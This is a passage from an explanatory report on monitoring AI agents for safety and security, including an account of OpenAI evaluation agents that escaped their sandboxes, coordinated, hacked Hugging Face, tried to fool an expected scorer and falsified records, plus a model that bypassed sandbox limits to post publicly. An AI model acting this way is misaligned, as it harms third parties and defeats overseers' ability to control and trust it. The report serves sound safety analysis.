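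Clio is too slow and too coarse to stop a single dangerous request. To protect privacy, it also hides groups of conversations below a minimum size. If that minimum were 100, a fraudster's 30 unusual conversations would not appear as a group.

OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to find and diagnose a model's mistakes from users' reactions. A user who writes "I told you not to delete that" has in effect labelled the error without extra work. The method should work better for functional safety than for security, because a criminal who gets what they asked for has no reason to complain. It also can't find errors that users don't notice.

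### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

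Nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that they had a general way to cheat within four hours. But they expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify any agent that had found the answer improperly, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that fooling the scorer, more than stealing answers, was the main motive for the attack. As far as they know, OpenAI had never built such a scorer.

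The agents also experimented with falsifying their own records. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false entries, all small, easily noticed tests. Greenblatt reports no successful change to the master copy in the period studied. The agents had begun to act like Anderson's clandestine user, although they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

#### Alerts before and after the breach

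OpenAI's account shows that its staff and monitors noticed related activity several times:

| Date (2026) | What staff or monitors noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in late June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
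| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared server | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server, took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Staff detected suspicious internal activity | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and began containment on 20 July |

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) makes the same criticism. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It says the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

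The detectors worked better than the response to their alerts. The monitor raised a correct alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but people decided to let the run continue. One likely reason is that the alert seemed to have an innocent explanation. A security analyst who traces strange activity to the company's own test would normally close the case, because there is no intruder. Signs of hacking are also weak evidence of a problem in a test that asks every agent to hack something. It would have been more useful to ask whether the activity had spread beyond the sandbox.

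The response on 5 July was more thorough, but it addressed only the server. The agents still tended to keep searching for a way around an obstacle, and they found another weakness soon after the evaluations restarted.

#### Why neither account of causes fits

Some of the causes that functional safety engineers look for were present, since the evaluation contained impossible tasks and the server software had flaws. But a safety engineer would normally estimate how often ordinary use would trigger such a flaw, and these agents were searching for one. If a thousand agents each have a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is

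1 − 0.99^1,000 = 99.996%

The agents could also share what they found, so one agent's success was enough for all of them. Calculations that assume failures are random and independent don't work for a group that searches and communicates.

A security specialist would probably not have listed OpenAI's own test agents among the likely attackers of Hugging Face. No outsider directed the agents, and they had no apparent grudge against Hugging Face or plan to profit from the attack. In Anderson's ranking, they most closely match a legitimate user who abuses their access. However, Anderson expected a security officer to identify such a user afterwards and to compare their behaviour with their past record. A newly launched agent has no past record, and identifying the responsible agent a day later does little good.

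Hugging Face could respond without knowing the cause. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police about the attack before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The usual security responses to a break-in applied whoever or whatever was behind it. OpenAI had the classification problem, because the same events were both a malfunction in its own systems and an attack on another company's.

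The breach was a security failure, caused by poor isolation and shared credentials. It also resulted from a badly specified task, which is close to the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers in cars. An engineer who addressed only one of these problems would leave in place either the security gaps or the task that keeps agents looking for them.

Simplex avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on why the untrusted controller misbehaves. An evaluation also has an unusually good safe state, since halting it loses only some computing time. OpenAI could therefore have had a rule that automatically stopped the run at the first sign of activity outside the sandbox, before anyone worked out the cause. The rule would have caused some false alarms, and it would have helped only if a monitor could detect the activity. It also could not have offered Simplex's guarantee, because nobody at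 OpenAI could have calculated how close the agents were to an unknown flaw.

### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the evaluation to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That may be right, but the alert of 27 June shows that detection alone would not have been enough.

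OpenAI had already changed how it monitored another model after problems in internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes that model, which was built to work on its own for long periods. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post results only on the company's internal chat, but it got round the sandbox's restrictions and posted them publicly on GitHub because the benchmark's instructions said to. In another, it reached a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's tests before deployment had caught neither kind of behaviour.

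OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. However, one missed action, which others might reasonably consider serious, was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop if it had not timed out. The replays were imperfect because the model did not always repeat its earlier actions.

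OpenAI has also compared its monitor's flags with problems that its employees reported. In an online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a reader called this a weak test because it doesn't include behaviour designed to escape the monitor. Another participant replied that the model would have to plan such behaviour itself, and that current models would probably reveal the plan in their written reasoning. That argument depends on the reasoning staying readable and on someone monitoring it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI increased its scrutiny of agents' reasoning, tool use and actions after the breach.

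Rein and Kaufman tested OpenAI's internal agent monitoring for three weeks, with access to its code and staff, and found gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out the newer system. It has four automated layers followed by a human response:

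- Layer 0: activation probes
- Layer 1: a model-based reviewer
- Layer 2: an investigative agent
- Layer 3: an automated investigation

The system uses the kind of layered screening described earlier. OpenAI evaluates it with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for weaknesses.

Coverage is the share of activity that a monitor checks, while the detection rate is the share of problems in that activity that it catches. If a company monitored 90% of its agents' activity and caught 80% of the problems there, it would catch 72% of all problems, assuming they were spread evenly. They may not be if agents can choose where to act. Even with full coverage, the monitor would still miss 20% of problems.

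### Selective disclosure, missing denominators and undetected failures

Companies decide what to publish beyond what the law requires. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. These give useful detail about individual cases, but readers can infer little from them about how many cases there were. A company that looks hard for problems and publishes freely will also appear to have more of them than one that does neither. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation.

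The Hugging Face investigation went further than a company's own account, but OpenAI set its limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that the report discloses any redaction important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

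Online readers of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when the company controls access and can redact the text. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back to examine more data. The report is good evidence of what the agents did and wrote during that week, but not of how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, because the agreement excluded that question.

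Even a complete and honestly kept log contains only the failures somebody noticed. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to its long-running model several weeks earlier. The same day, its staff concluded that OpenAI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face a week before. The statement may have been accurate, since it concerned one model's internal use and not the hacking evaluations, but it could easily have reassured readers too much.

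Audits of unflagged activity can set an upper limit on how much a monitor has missed. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen runs that the monitor passed and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such runs contains a problem they would recognise. Among 10 million such runs, up to 10,000 could still contain one. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would mean reading about 300,000 runs. If a company gave that work to another model, it would need to know how often that model misses problems.

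## What counts of the literature show

Research papers are public and anyone can count them, whereas companies choose which incidents to disclose. A count of papers can show how often functional safety and security researchers build monitors and how many papers deal with both subjects, but not whether the monitors work or who uses them.

Mirto and colleagues made such a count for AI agents in a mapping study, a type of review that classifies and counts publications without judging the strength of their results.

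### A map of 262 papers on AI agents

The papers all concern validation, which here covers testing, monitoring and arguing that a system is fit for use. "Agent" is a broad term too. A system qualifies if it acts over several steps, so the collection includes drones and other autonomous machines as well as language models that use tools. Mirto and colleagues built it like this:

1. Search: they queried five databases for papers first made public between January 2019 and March 2026, which gave 4,767 different records.
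2. Triage: one reviewer read the titles, then the abstracts, and kept 506 records. Another 49 candidates came from citation searches and informal sources such as blogs and conversations.
3. Full text: the same reviewer read the 555 candidates and kept 262.
4. Main concern: each paper went into one of five groups.
5. Approach: each paper received a tag for every kind of evidence it contributed, from a list of six. The "runtime monitor" tag means that the paper contributes a mechanism that watches a running agent and detects, blocks or contains violations during the session.

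| Main concern of the paper | Papers | With a new benchmark | With a runtime monitor | Share with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (does the agent do its task well?) | 105 | 97 | 8 | 8% |
| Safety, including security | 61 | 38 | 32 | 52% |
| Interaction between agents | 47 | 36 | 10 | 21% |
| Regulation | 35 | 8 | 6 | 17% |
| Change over time | 14 | 4 | 2 | 14% |
| All | 262 | 183 | 58 | 22% |

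About 70% of the papers contribute a benchmark and 22% contribute a monitor. More than half of the monitors are in the safety group, but Mirto and colleagues warn that this is partly because they define the group to include work on enforcing limits while a system runs, so a paper about a monitor often falls in that group.

Their definition of a monitor is also fairly narrow. Eleven papers have a separate tag for methods that detect drift after deployment and trigger retraining or a return to an earlier version. Counting these as monitors too would raise the total to 69, or fewer if some papers have both tags.

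Only 14 papers are mainly about whether evidence about an agent stays valid as the agent changes. Two of them contribute a runtime monitor, and five contribute a method for detecting drift. An agent's tools, memory and instructions can all change after testing, and Mirto and colleagues found no established way to decide when such a change makes the earlier test results out of date.

Most of the research was also done outside real-world use. Agents worked in simulated environments in 175 papers and in real ones in 54, and in 190 papers no human was involved in the agent's work. The literature is therefore of little help in understanding failures like the one at OpenAI in June 2026, when a monitor raised a correct alert and people decided to let the evaluation continue.

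### Functional safety and security within the safety group

Mirto and colleagues put functional safety and security in one group because the two can interact. For example, an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page could cause an agent to send a dangerous command to a machine. They then divided the 61 papers by subject:

| | Functional safety only | Security only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 23 | 29 | 9 |
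| Runtime monitor | 12 (52%) | 13 (45%) | 7 (78%) |
| New benchmark | 13 (57%) | 21 (72%) | 4 (44%) |
| Validation with a physical process | 5 (22%) | 0 | 1 (11%) |
| Assurance case | 3 (13%) | 0 | 0 |
| Drift detection | 0 | 0 | 2 (22%) |

The two kinds of specialist paper contribute monitors at similar rates, 52% and 45%. But the groups are small. If the papers were a random sample from a larger literature, the seven-point difference would have a margin of error of about 27 points, so the true rates could be equal or could differ widely in either direction.

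Safety and security papers are tagged as covering monitoring at similar rates, but their methods mostly differ. The same tag can cover a fallback controller for a drone and a filter for malicious prompts. Mirto and colleagues describe functional safety papers as relying on hazard analysis, fallback limits and mathematical proofs that a system stays within a safe region. The security papers filter text by its meaning, isolate untrusted prompts and restrict an agent's permissions.

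#### How small is the overlap?

Nine of the 61 papers (15%) address both functional safety and security. They make up 28% of the 32 papers that address functional safety and 24% of the 38 that address security.

It is hard to say what share one should expect. If the two subjects were spread independently over all 262 papers, the expected number covering both would be

32 × 38 ÷ 262 = 4.6

An overlap of nine is about twice what chance would predict, but neighbouring subjects nearly always overlap more than chance, so this is weak evidence that functional safety and security are closely connected. The count shows that most papers specialise. Showing that the two subjects are unusually separate would require the same calculation for other pairs of neighbouring subjects.

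Papers that address both functional safety and security seem to contribute monitors most often, as seven of the nine do. Of the 61 papers in the safety group, 32 contribute a monitor, and 22% of those address both subjects, compared with 7% of the others. This would fit the earlier argument that functional safety and security can share a response. But the pattern is only suggestive, because if the 32 monitors were distributed at random among the 61 papers, at least seven would be in the combined group about one time in ten.

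Addressing both safety and security also doesn't guarantee that the protections work together. Mirto and colleagues leave open whether defences against prompt injection interfere with a controlled shutdown. For instance, a filter might block a command that the agent must send to shut down a machine safely.

### How the method affects the comparison

The two zeros in the security column depend heavily on how Mirto and colleagues found and sorted the papers, although they look like the clearest evidence of a divide.

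#### Assurance cases

Under the coding rules, a paper goes into the regulation group if its main output is an assurance case (a structured argument that a system is acceptable), even if the argument is about a safety mechanism. Of the 31 papers with an assurance case, 20 are in that group and 8 are in the group on change over time.

The zero for assurance cases in the security column is very weak evidence of whether security researchers write them. A paper with an assurance case showing that a hospital's AI agent can resist attack would count as regulation, not security. Mirto and colleagues do mention assurance cases for security, but in their discussion of regulatory work.

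#### Physical systems and the IEEE papers

The other count of zero is for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. A paper gets this tag only if it tests its system together with the physical process, in a simulation or on real hardware. None of the 29 security papers does this.

All six papers in the safety group that do this came from one engineering database, IEEE Xplore. Without the papers found only there, the safety group shrinks from 61 papers to 35, and the contrast between functional safety and security disappears because neither has any work of this kind.

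IEEE Xplore supplied 2,414 of the 5,187 records that Mirto and colleagues first retrieved, and 110 of the final 262 papers came from it alone. Its influence is so large partly because they searched it with a broader query. In most databases, they required a word about agents, a word about validation and a word about multi-step behaviour, such as "tool use" or "memory". For IEEE Xplore, they dropped the third requirement and accepted a wide range of assurance terms, including "safety", "security", "monitoring" and "runtime".

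This affects the monitor counts as well. IEEE-only papers account for 17 of the 32 monitor papers in the safety group:

share with a monitor, IEEE-only papers = 17 ÷ 26 = 65%

share with a monitor, remaining papers = 15 ÷ 35 = 43%

The published tables don't split these figures into functional safety and security, so the two percentages, 52% and 45%, might not be similar without the IEEE papers. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because Mirto and colleagues searched the main machine learning conferences only through arXiv and Semantic Scholar and may have missed security work published there.

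#### One reviewer's decisions

The reviewer rejected 4,261 records during triage, and nobody checked a sample of them. If 1% of those rejections were mistakes, the collection is missing about 43 papers, or one for every six it contains.

A second reviewer did check the main concern of every included paper, and agreed with the first on 226 of 262, or 86.3%. Two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 27% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

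kappa = (0.863 − 0.271) ÷ (1 − 0.271) = 0.81

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the labels are fairly reliable. However, 24 of the 36 disagreements were about whether a paper belonged in the safety group. The second reviewer would have put 69 papers in that group instead of 61.

Only the first reviewer assigned the tags for monitors and other approaches. The results are sensitive to individual decisions because the numbers are small. If another reader decided that three of the specialist papers covered both functional safety and security, the overlap would rise from 15% to 20%.

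#### Different systems and a young literature

Functional safety and security papers may also differ because they study different systems. Mirto and colleagues didn't record which papers were about language models, but they note that most work on physical systems and assurance cases comes from engineering research on autonomous and safety-critical equipment, while the benchmarks mainly reflect research on language-model agents.

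Researchers would choose different methods for a drone and for an agent that only reads and writes documents, even if a single profession studied both. A drone has a stopping distance and can hit someone, while anyone who can put text in front of the agent can try to give it instructions. Separating the effect of the profession from the effect of the system would require comparing functional safety and security papers on the same kind of system, which the coding sheet doesn't allow.

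The security papers are also very recent, with 27 of the 29 appearing between January 2025 and March 2026. Researchers have had little time to combine the two subjects, which may explain some of the separation.

### Monitoring of conventional machine learning

Naveed and colleagues counted a different part of the literature, the monitoring of ordinary machine learning systems in use, such as models that detect fraud or forecast demand. They found 9,147 results in six databases and another 109 candidates by searching references and citations. The final 136 studies date from 2009 to early 2025. One hundred are formal publications from journals, conferences and workshops, and 36 are "gray" sources, such as preprints, blogs, company websites and instructions for monitoring tools.

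The table shows how many studies Naveed and colleagues list under four of the goals they identified. A study can have more than one goal.

| Goal of the monitoring | Formal publications (of 100) | Gray sources (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect worsening model performance | 30 (30%) | 15 (42%) |
| Evaluate the system's quality continuously | 21 (21%) | 14 (39%) |
| Keep operation safe and reliable | 22 (22%) | 5 (14%) |
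| Protect privacy | 2 (2%) | 1 (3%) |

Naveed and colleagues give lower percentages because they divide by the roughly 240 goals mentioned across all the studies, not the number of studies. For example, they report 18.8% for detecting worsening performance, which is a goal in 45 of the 136 studies (33%).

The reasons studies give for monitoring follow the same pattern. Declining performance accounts for 28% in gray sources and 13% in formal publications, while safety violations account for 8% and 17%, respectively. Data drift, a change in the inputs, also gets nearly twice as much emphasis in gray sources. Attacks on security and privacy account for 5% or less in both. These percentages are probably also shares of all the reasons mentioned.

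#### Academic and industry priorities

Naveed and colleagues suggest that companies care more about performance and drift because these affect their products directly. Academic publications give more attention to physical systems, where a wrong prediction can injure someone. About a quarter of the formal publications deal with such systems.

Comparing formal and gray sources gives only a rough idea of how academia and industry differ. About a third of the gray sources are arXiv preprints, and the formal publications include papers about monitoring systems at Amazon and LinkedIn. Many of the remaining gray sources describe commercial or open-source tools, so they show what toolmakers offer, which may differ from what users need most.

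Monitors of live systems often lack correct answers to check outputs against. Gray sources mention this problem nearly three times as often as formal publications do, and Naveed and colleagues think one reason is that academic researchers often assume the answers are available. A researcher working with old loan records already knows which approvals were mistakes, but a bank may not find out for months whether a loan it approved was one.

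Formal publications are more likely than gray sources to report tests. Gray sources are the closest to commercial products, but they give the least evidence about how well the monitors work. Of the 136 studies, 72 tested their ideas in laboratory experiments, simulations or similar settings, and 18 did research in an industrial setting or with practitioners. All but one of those 18 are formal publications. Another 32 offered a solution with no evaluation beyond a small example. Of these, 22 are gray sources, or 61% of all the gray sources.

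#### Why attacks barely appear

The small share of work on attacks probably reflects a real lack of attention, but the classification makes the share look smaller than it is. Naveed and colleagues sort monitored aspects into data, model behaviour, operations and infrastructure, responsible use, and business value. They have no separate category for security, so work on attacks is spread across several others. For instance, they count malicious inputs as a kind of out-of-distribution data, and resistance to hostile inputs as part of a model's robustness.

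One of the 136 studies is *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, by Javadi, Norval and colleagues (2021). Detecting misuse is a typical security task, but Naveed and colleagues list the study under "safe and reliable operation" and cite it as an example of reducing safety risks. Anyone comparing their totals for safety and security would therefore wrongly count it as safety research.

The search may also have favoured some fields over others. It used terms related to monitoring and machine learning, but a security researcher might call a similar system a defence or a detector.

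### What the two studies leave out

Adding the 58 monitor papers in the first study to the 136 studies in the second would not give a meaningful total, because the two cover different periods and each excludes much of what the other includes. The table applies both studies' selection rules to five typical papers.

| Subject of the paper | Mirto and colleagues | Naveed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
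| Rules that check the commands of a language-model agent | Included | Excluded, because it concerns a language model |
| A system for monitoring drift in a bank's fraud model | Excluded, because the model doesn't act over several steps | Included |
| A safeguard classifier for single chatbot answers | Excluded, because it covers one exchange at a time | Excluded, because it concerns a language model |
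| A new out-of-distribution detector for photographs | Excluded, because it only interprets images | Excluded, because it presents only a detection method |
| Intrusion detection for an office network | Excluded, because the network isn't an agent | Excluded, because the network isn't a machine learning system |

The last three rows show a serious gap. Many of the experiments described earlier study out-of-distribution detectors and safeguard classifiers, and security monitoring began with intrusion detection. Naveed and colleagues write that they found many papers presenting only a new method for detecting drift or out-of-distribution inputs. They excluded these because the papers didn't connect the method to the rest of the monitoring process.

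Each study can therefore show what researchers emphasise within its own area, but the two together can't show which monitoring methods researchers study most. A proper comparison would need one set of rules for all five rows. It would also have to count security papers under the names that security researchers use, or the result would again depend on vocabulary.

### Surveys of monitors for perception

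Surveys fill part of this gap for perception, the interpretation of camera images and other sensor data. They describe methods without counting every paper, so they are better evidence of which topics researchers cover than of how much attention each gets.

Ferreira and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for starting with the published papers and sorting them into categories. Most papers are about detecting wrong predictions, so a survey built this way becomes a catalogue of detectors. Ferreira and colleagues instead started from a safety engineer's questions: which threats matter, what the monitor must do, how it detects a problem, how the system reacts and how to evaluate the result. This makes it easier to notice topics few people have studied.

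One such topic is using hazard analysis to decide when a model's errors matter. If a car fails to detect an obstacle, the error may be harmless when the car is slow and the obstacle is far away, but fatal when the car is fast and the obstacle is close. A monitor could focus on the dangerous combinations and ignore many of the others, which might reduce false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues found related work on the safety of machine learning, but none that applied the idea to monitors.

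Experimental results also conflict. In one comparison, several detectors performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them. The number of papers about a method is therefore a poor guide to how well it works.

The survey by Ferreira and colleagues came out in 2025, but they submitted it in July 2022 and revised it in June 2024, so it can't cover the most recent work. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) is a newer survey.

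Both surveys use "safety" in the title, and both cover deliberate attacks. Ferreira and colleagues list four threats: errors on familiar inputs, new kinds of object, changes in conditions, and adversarial inputs. Schotschneider and colleagues list three similar ones: generalisation errors, out-of-distribution inputs, and adversarial attacks. This suggests that researchers who study perception consider attacks part of their own work.

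But they cover security more narrowly than a security specialist would. The four threats in the older survey all concern what reaches the model through its sensors, so they exclude an intruder who breaks into the car's computer and switches off the monitor. Covering faults and attacks in one survey is also much easier than detecting both with one monitor, as the tests by Lorenz and colleagues showed.

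### Collaboration between researchers

Counts of papers by subject can't show whether researchers in two fields work together. A functional safety specialist and a security specialist might write separate papers but discuss them every week. Co-authorship is more direct evidence because it records who has worked with whom.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics here means research on subjects such as fairness, accountability and social harm. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched for keywords and had a language model remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They then labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and measured how often co-authors belonged to the same group.

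Of the collaborations, 83.1% were between researchers in the same group, either safety or ethics. If the two groups were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, about half would be. The links between the groups also depended heavily on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

Other figures in the same study make the separation look less complete. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other in the network, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But ethics researchers were even less connected to one another, with 15.0% of pairs within five steps.

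None of these figures measures the divide between functional safety and security. The study's safety keywords include "out-of-distribution" and "fail-safe", but also "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection". If someone who detects unfamiliar images wrote a paper with someone who studies jailbreaks, the study would probably count the paper as a collaboration within safety. The instructions to the language model also excluded work on traditional cybersecurity, so many security specialists would not appear in the network.

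Researchers could still use Roytburg and Miller's method to measure the divide between safety and security, but they would have to split the safety group in two and add the conferences where functional safety engineers and security specialists usually publish. Of the 12 conferences in the existing study, only the conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning refers to security in its name, and it supplied 112 of the 6,442 papers.

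## Why some areas are studied more than others

Researchers publish many tests of monitors on unfamiliar images and deliberate attacks, but far fewer studies of slow change in systems already in use. Only 14 of the 262 agent papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped are mainly about change over time. This gap has four common explanations, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it is right |
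|---|---|
| Some problems are easier to measure | Companies and universities both favour problems with ready-made labels |
| Outsiders lack data from deployed systems | Universities avoid problems that need live records, but companies study them |
| Companies follow commercial incentives | Companies publish less than universities on problems that could hurt sales |
| Research follows the law | Research grows on whatever the law requires companies to monitor |

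Most of the evidence comes from workshops, interviews and counts of papers. Workshops and interviews can document obstacles to people's work, but showing that these obstacles also determine what researchers study requires a comparison, and few such comparisons exist.

### Barriers that practitioners report

In April and May 2025, NIST held three online workshops on what makes deployed AI systems hard to monitor. One had 33 federal staff, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 people from a NIST consortium. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, combined their comments with a review of 87 papers. The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, came out in March 2026 and sorts monitoring into six categories:

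- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: does the service run consistently?
- Human factors: how do people and the system interact, and are the outputs clear and of good quality?
- Security: can the system withstand attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- Large-scale impacts: what wider effects does it have on people?

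Functional safety has no category of its own. A car's obstacle monitor and a check on whether a chatbot's answers have become less accurate would probably both count as functionality. The security category includes models that try to deceive their monitors, even if no outsider is involved.

Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop comments, while human factors took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors, such as how people change their behaviour as they get used to a system. But the reviewers calculated the two shares differently. They counted comments for the workshops and papers with at least one relevant passage for the literature, so a paper that mentions security once counts as much as one entirely about security.

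The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate research from practice. About 84 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, and about 42 said they deployed or distributed AI systems (participants could choose more than one role). Workshop participants suggested some of the papers, so the literature wasn't independent of the workshops.

Participants said one barrier was "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and that it was often unclear what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. Several mentioned cost, since human review and checks of long agent tasks are expensive, and a company has little reason to build a monitoring feature its customers won't pay for. One participant described waiting months for approval of a field study.

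Another asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" Software companies often have a security contact for reporting flaws, but a user whose agent deletes the wrong files with no attacker involved may not know whether to report it to that contact. Because safety and security are handled separately, the report may go to a team that considers it someone else's problem.

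NIST didn't record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The report also doesn't include how many people named each barrier, so it is good evidence that these barriers exist but doesn't show which ones matter most.

### Ease of measurement

A benchmark for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is easy to make because labeling the data takes almost no work. A researcher can combine two public image collections and label each image by the collection it came from. Labels for attacks are also easy to get if the researcher creates the attacks. Other researchers can then download the same files and compare their monitors within days.

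Slow change takes much longer to study. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and its error rate rises from 5% to 7% over a year. The bank learns whether each approval was a mistake 12 months later. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, needs roughly this many loans from the start of the year and as many again from the end:

7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200

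The 7.85 comes from the chosen 80% and 5%. A large bank may have enough loans, but the last labels will arrive two years after the first loan.

Even then, the researcher has only one example of slow change. Estimating a drift monitor's detection rate to within about ten percentage points would take about 60 such examples if the true rate is 80%. In an OOD benchmark, by contrast, every unfamiliar image is another test case. Researchers can imitate drift by gradually altering old data, but they choose what changes and how fast, so the test may not resemble what happens in use.

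People's responses to a monitor can also make the labels unreliable. A doctor who gives antibiotics after an alert may prevent sepsis, and the correct alert will then look like a false alarm in the patient's record.

Practitioners confirm that labels are a problem. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned missing reference data, the work involved in tracking performance over long periods, and the streetlight effect, which is the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. Rao and colleagues cite research that found that labels are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment.

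Engineers who build safety-critical systems have a related problem with defining what a monitor should measure. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports on ten interviews, mostly with people who develop machine learning for cars, telecommunications and similar uses. Five of the ten interviewees had this difficulty. A functional safety manager said of the confidence scores that networks give their own answers, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?"

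In ordinary software, an engineer can trace how a fault in one component spreads until it causes a failure. The interviewees had no comparable model of failure for a neural network, because they couldn't break it into parts and work out how each might fail. This makes it hard to turn a safety requirement into a condition a monitor can check, which was one of the steps in the earlier derivation of the car's braking threshold.

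A monitor also has to run within the limited processing power and memory of a car's computers. If it uses too much of either, it can delay the functions it is meant to protect. One interviewee added that putting detections through a second check discards some of the correct ones.

Difficulty of measurement is a documented barrier to building and testing monitors. It is probably also one reason researchers prefer OOD and attack detection, but it can't be the only one. Naveed and colleagues found that blogs, preprints and tool documentation cover declining performance more than formal publications do, even though they also mention missing labels more often. People who need to know whether a product is getting worse seem to work on the problem despite the difficulty.

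### The count of four papers on filtering

The main evidence on data access and commercial incentives comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five leading AI companies or six American universities. They classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research and found that only four addressed moderation and filtering. They conclude that such measures "remain virtually unresearched".

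Judging by their titles, two of the four papers are about screening advertisements at Google, one is about moderation in open-source software projects, and one is about moderating toxic content. None appears to be about a safeguard classifier for a chatbot. Anthropic's first paper on Constitutional Classifiers is about that subject and came out early in 2025, but it isn't one of the four.

The method makes omissions like this more likely. Strauss and colleagues first cut the collection roughly in half by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "security" and "oversight", but not "monitoring", "moderation" or "filter". A language model then rejected about 3,500 of the remaining papers. If 1% of those rejections were mistakes, 35 papers would be missing, almost nine times as many as the four they found.

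The paper doesn't report how often the language model agreed with human readers. It names the model as o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini in different places, so another team would have trouble repeating the work. Using a language model to sort thousands of abstracts is reasonable, but a few errors could greatly change a count of four.

Two models also estimated what share of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with systems after release. The estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%, but both models left many papers unclassified.

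The broad conclusion is more certain than the exact count. Even if there were actually 40 papers on moderation and filtering, they would make up only 3.4% of the safety and reliability collection.

The count is also out of date. Since March 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published detailed accounts of their monitors. Nobody seems to have repeated the count, so it isn't clear whether the share of such papers has risen. Most of this newer work is about misuse or misbehaving agents and provides little evidence about gradual decline.

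### Access to deployment data

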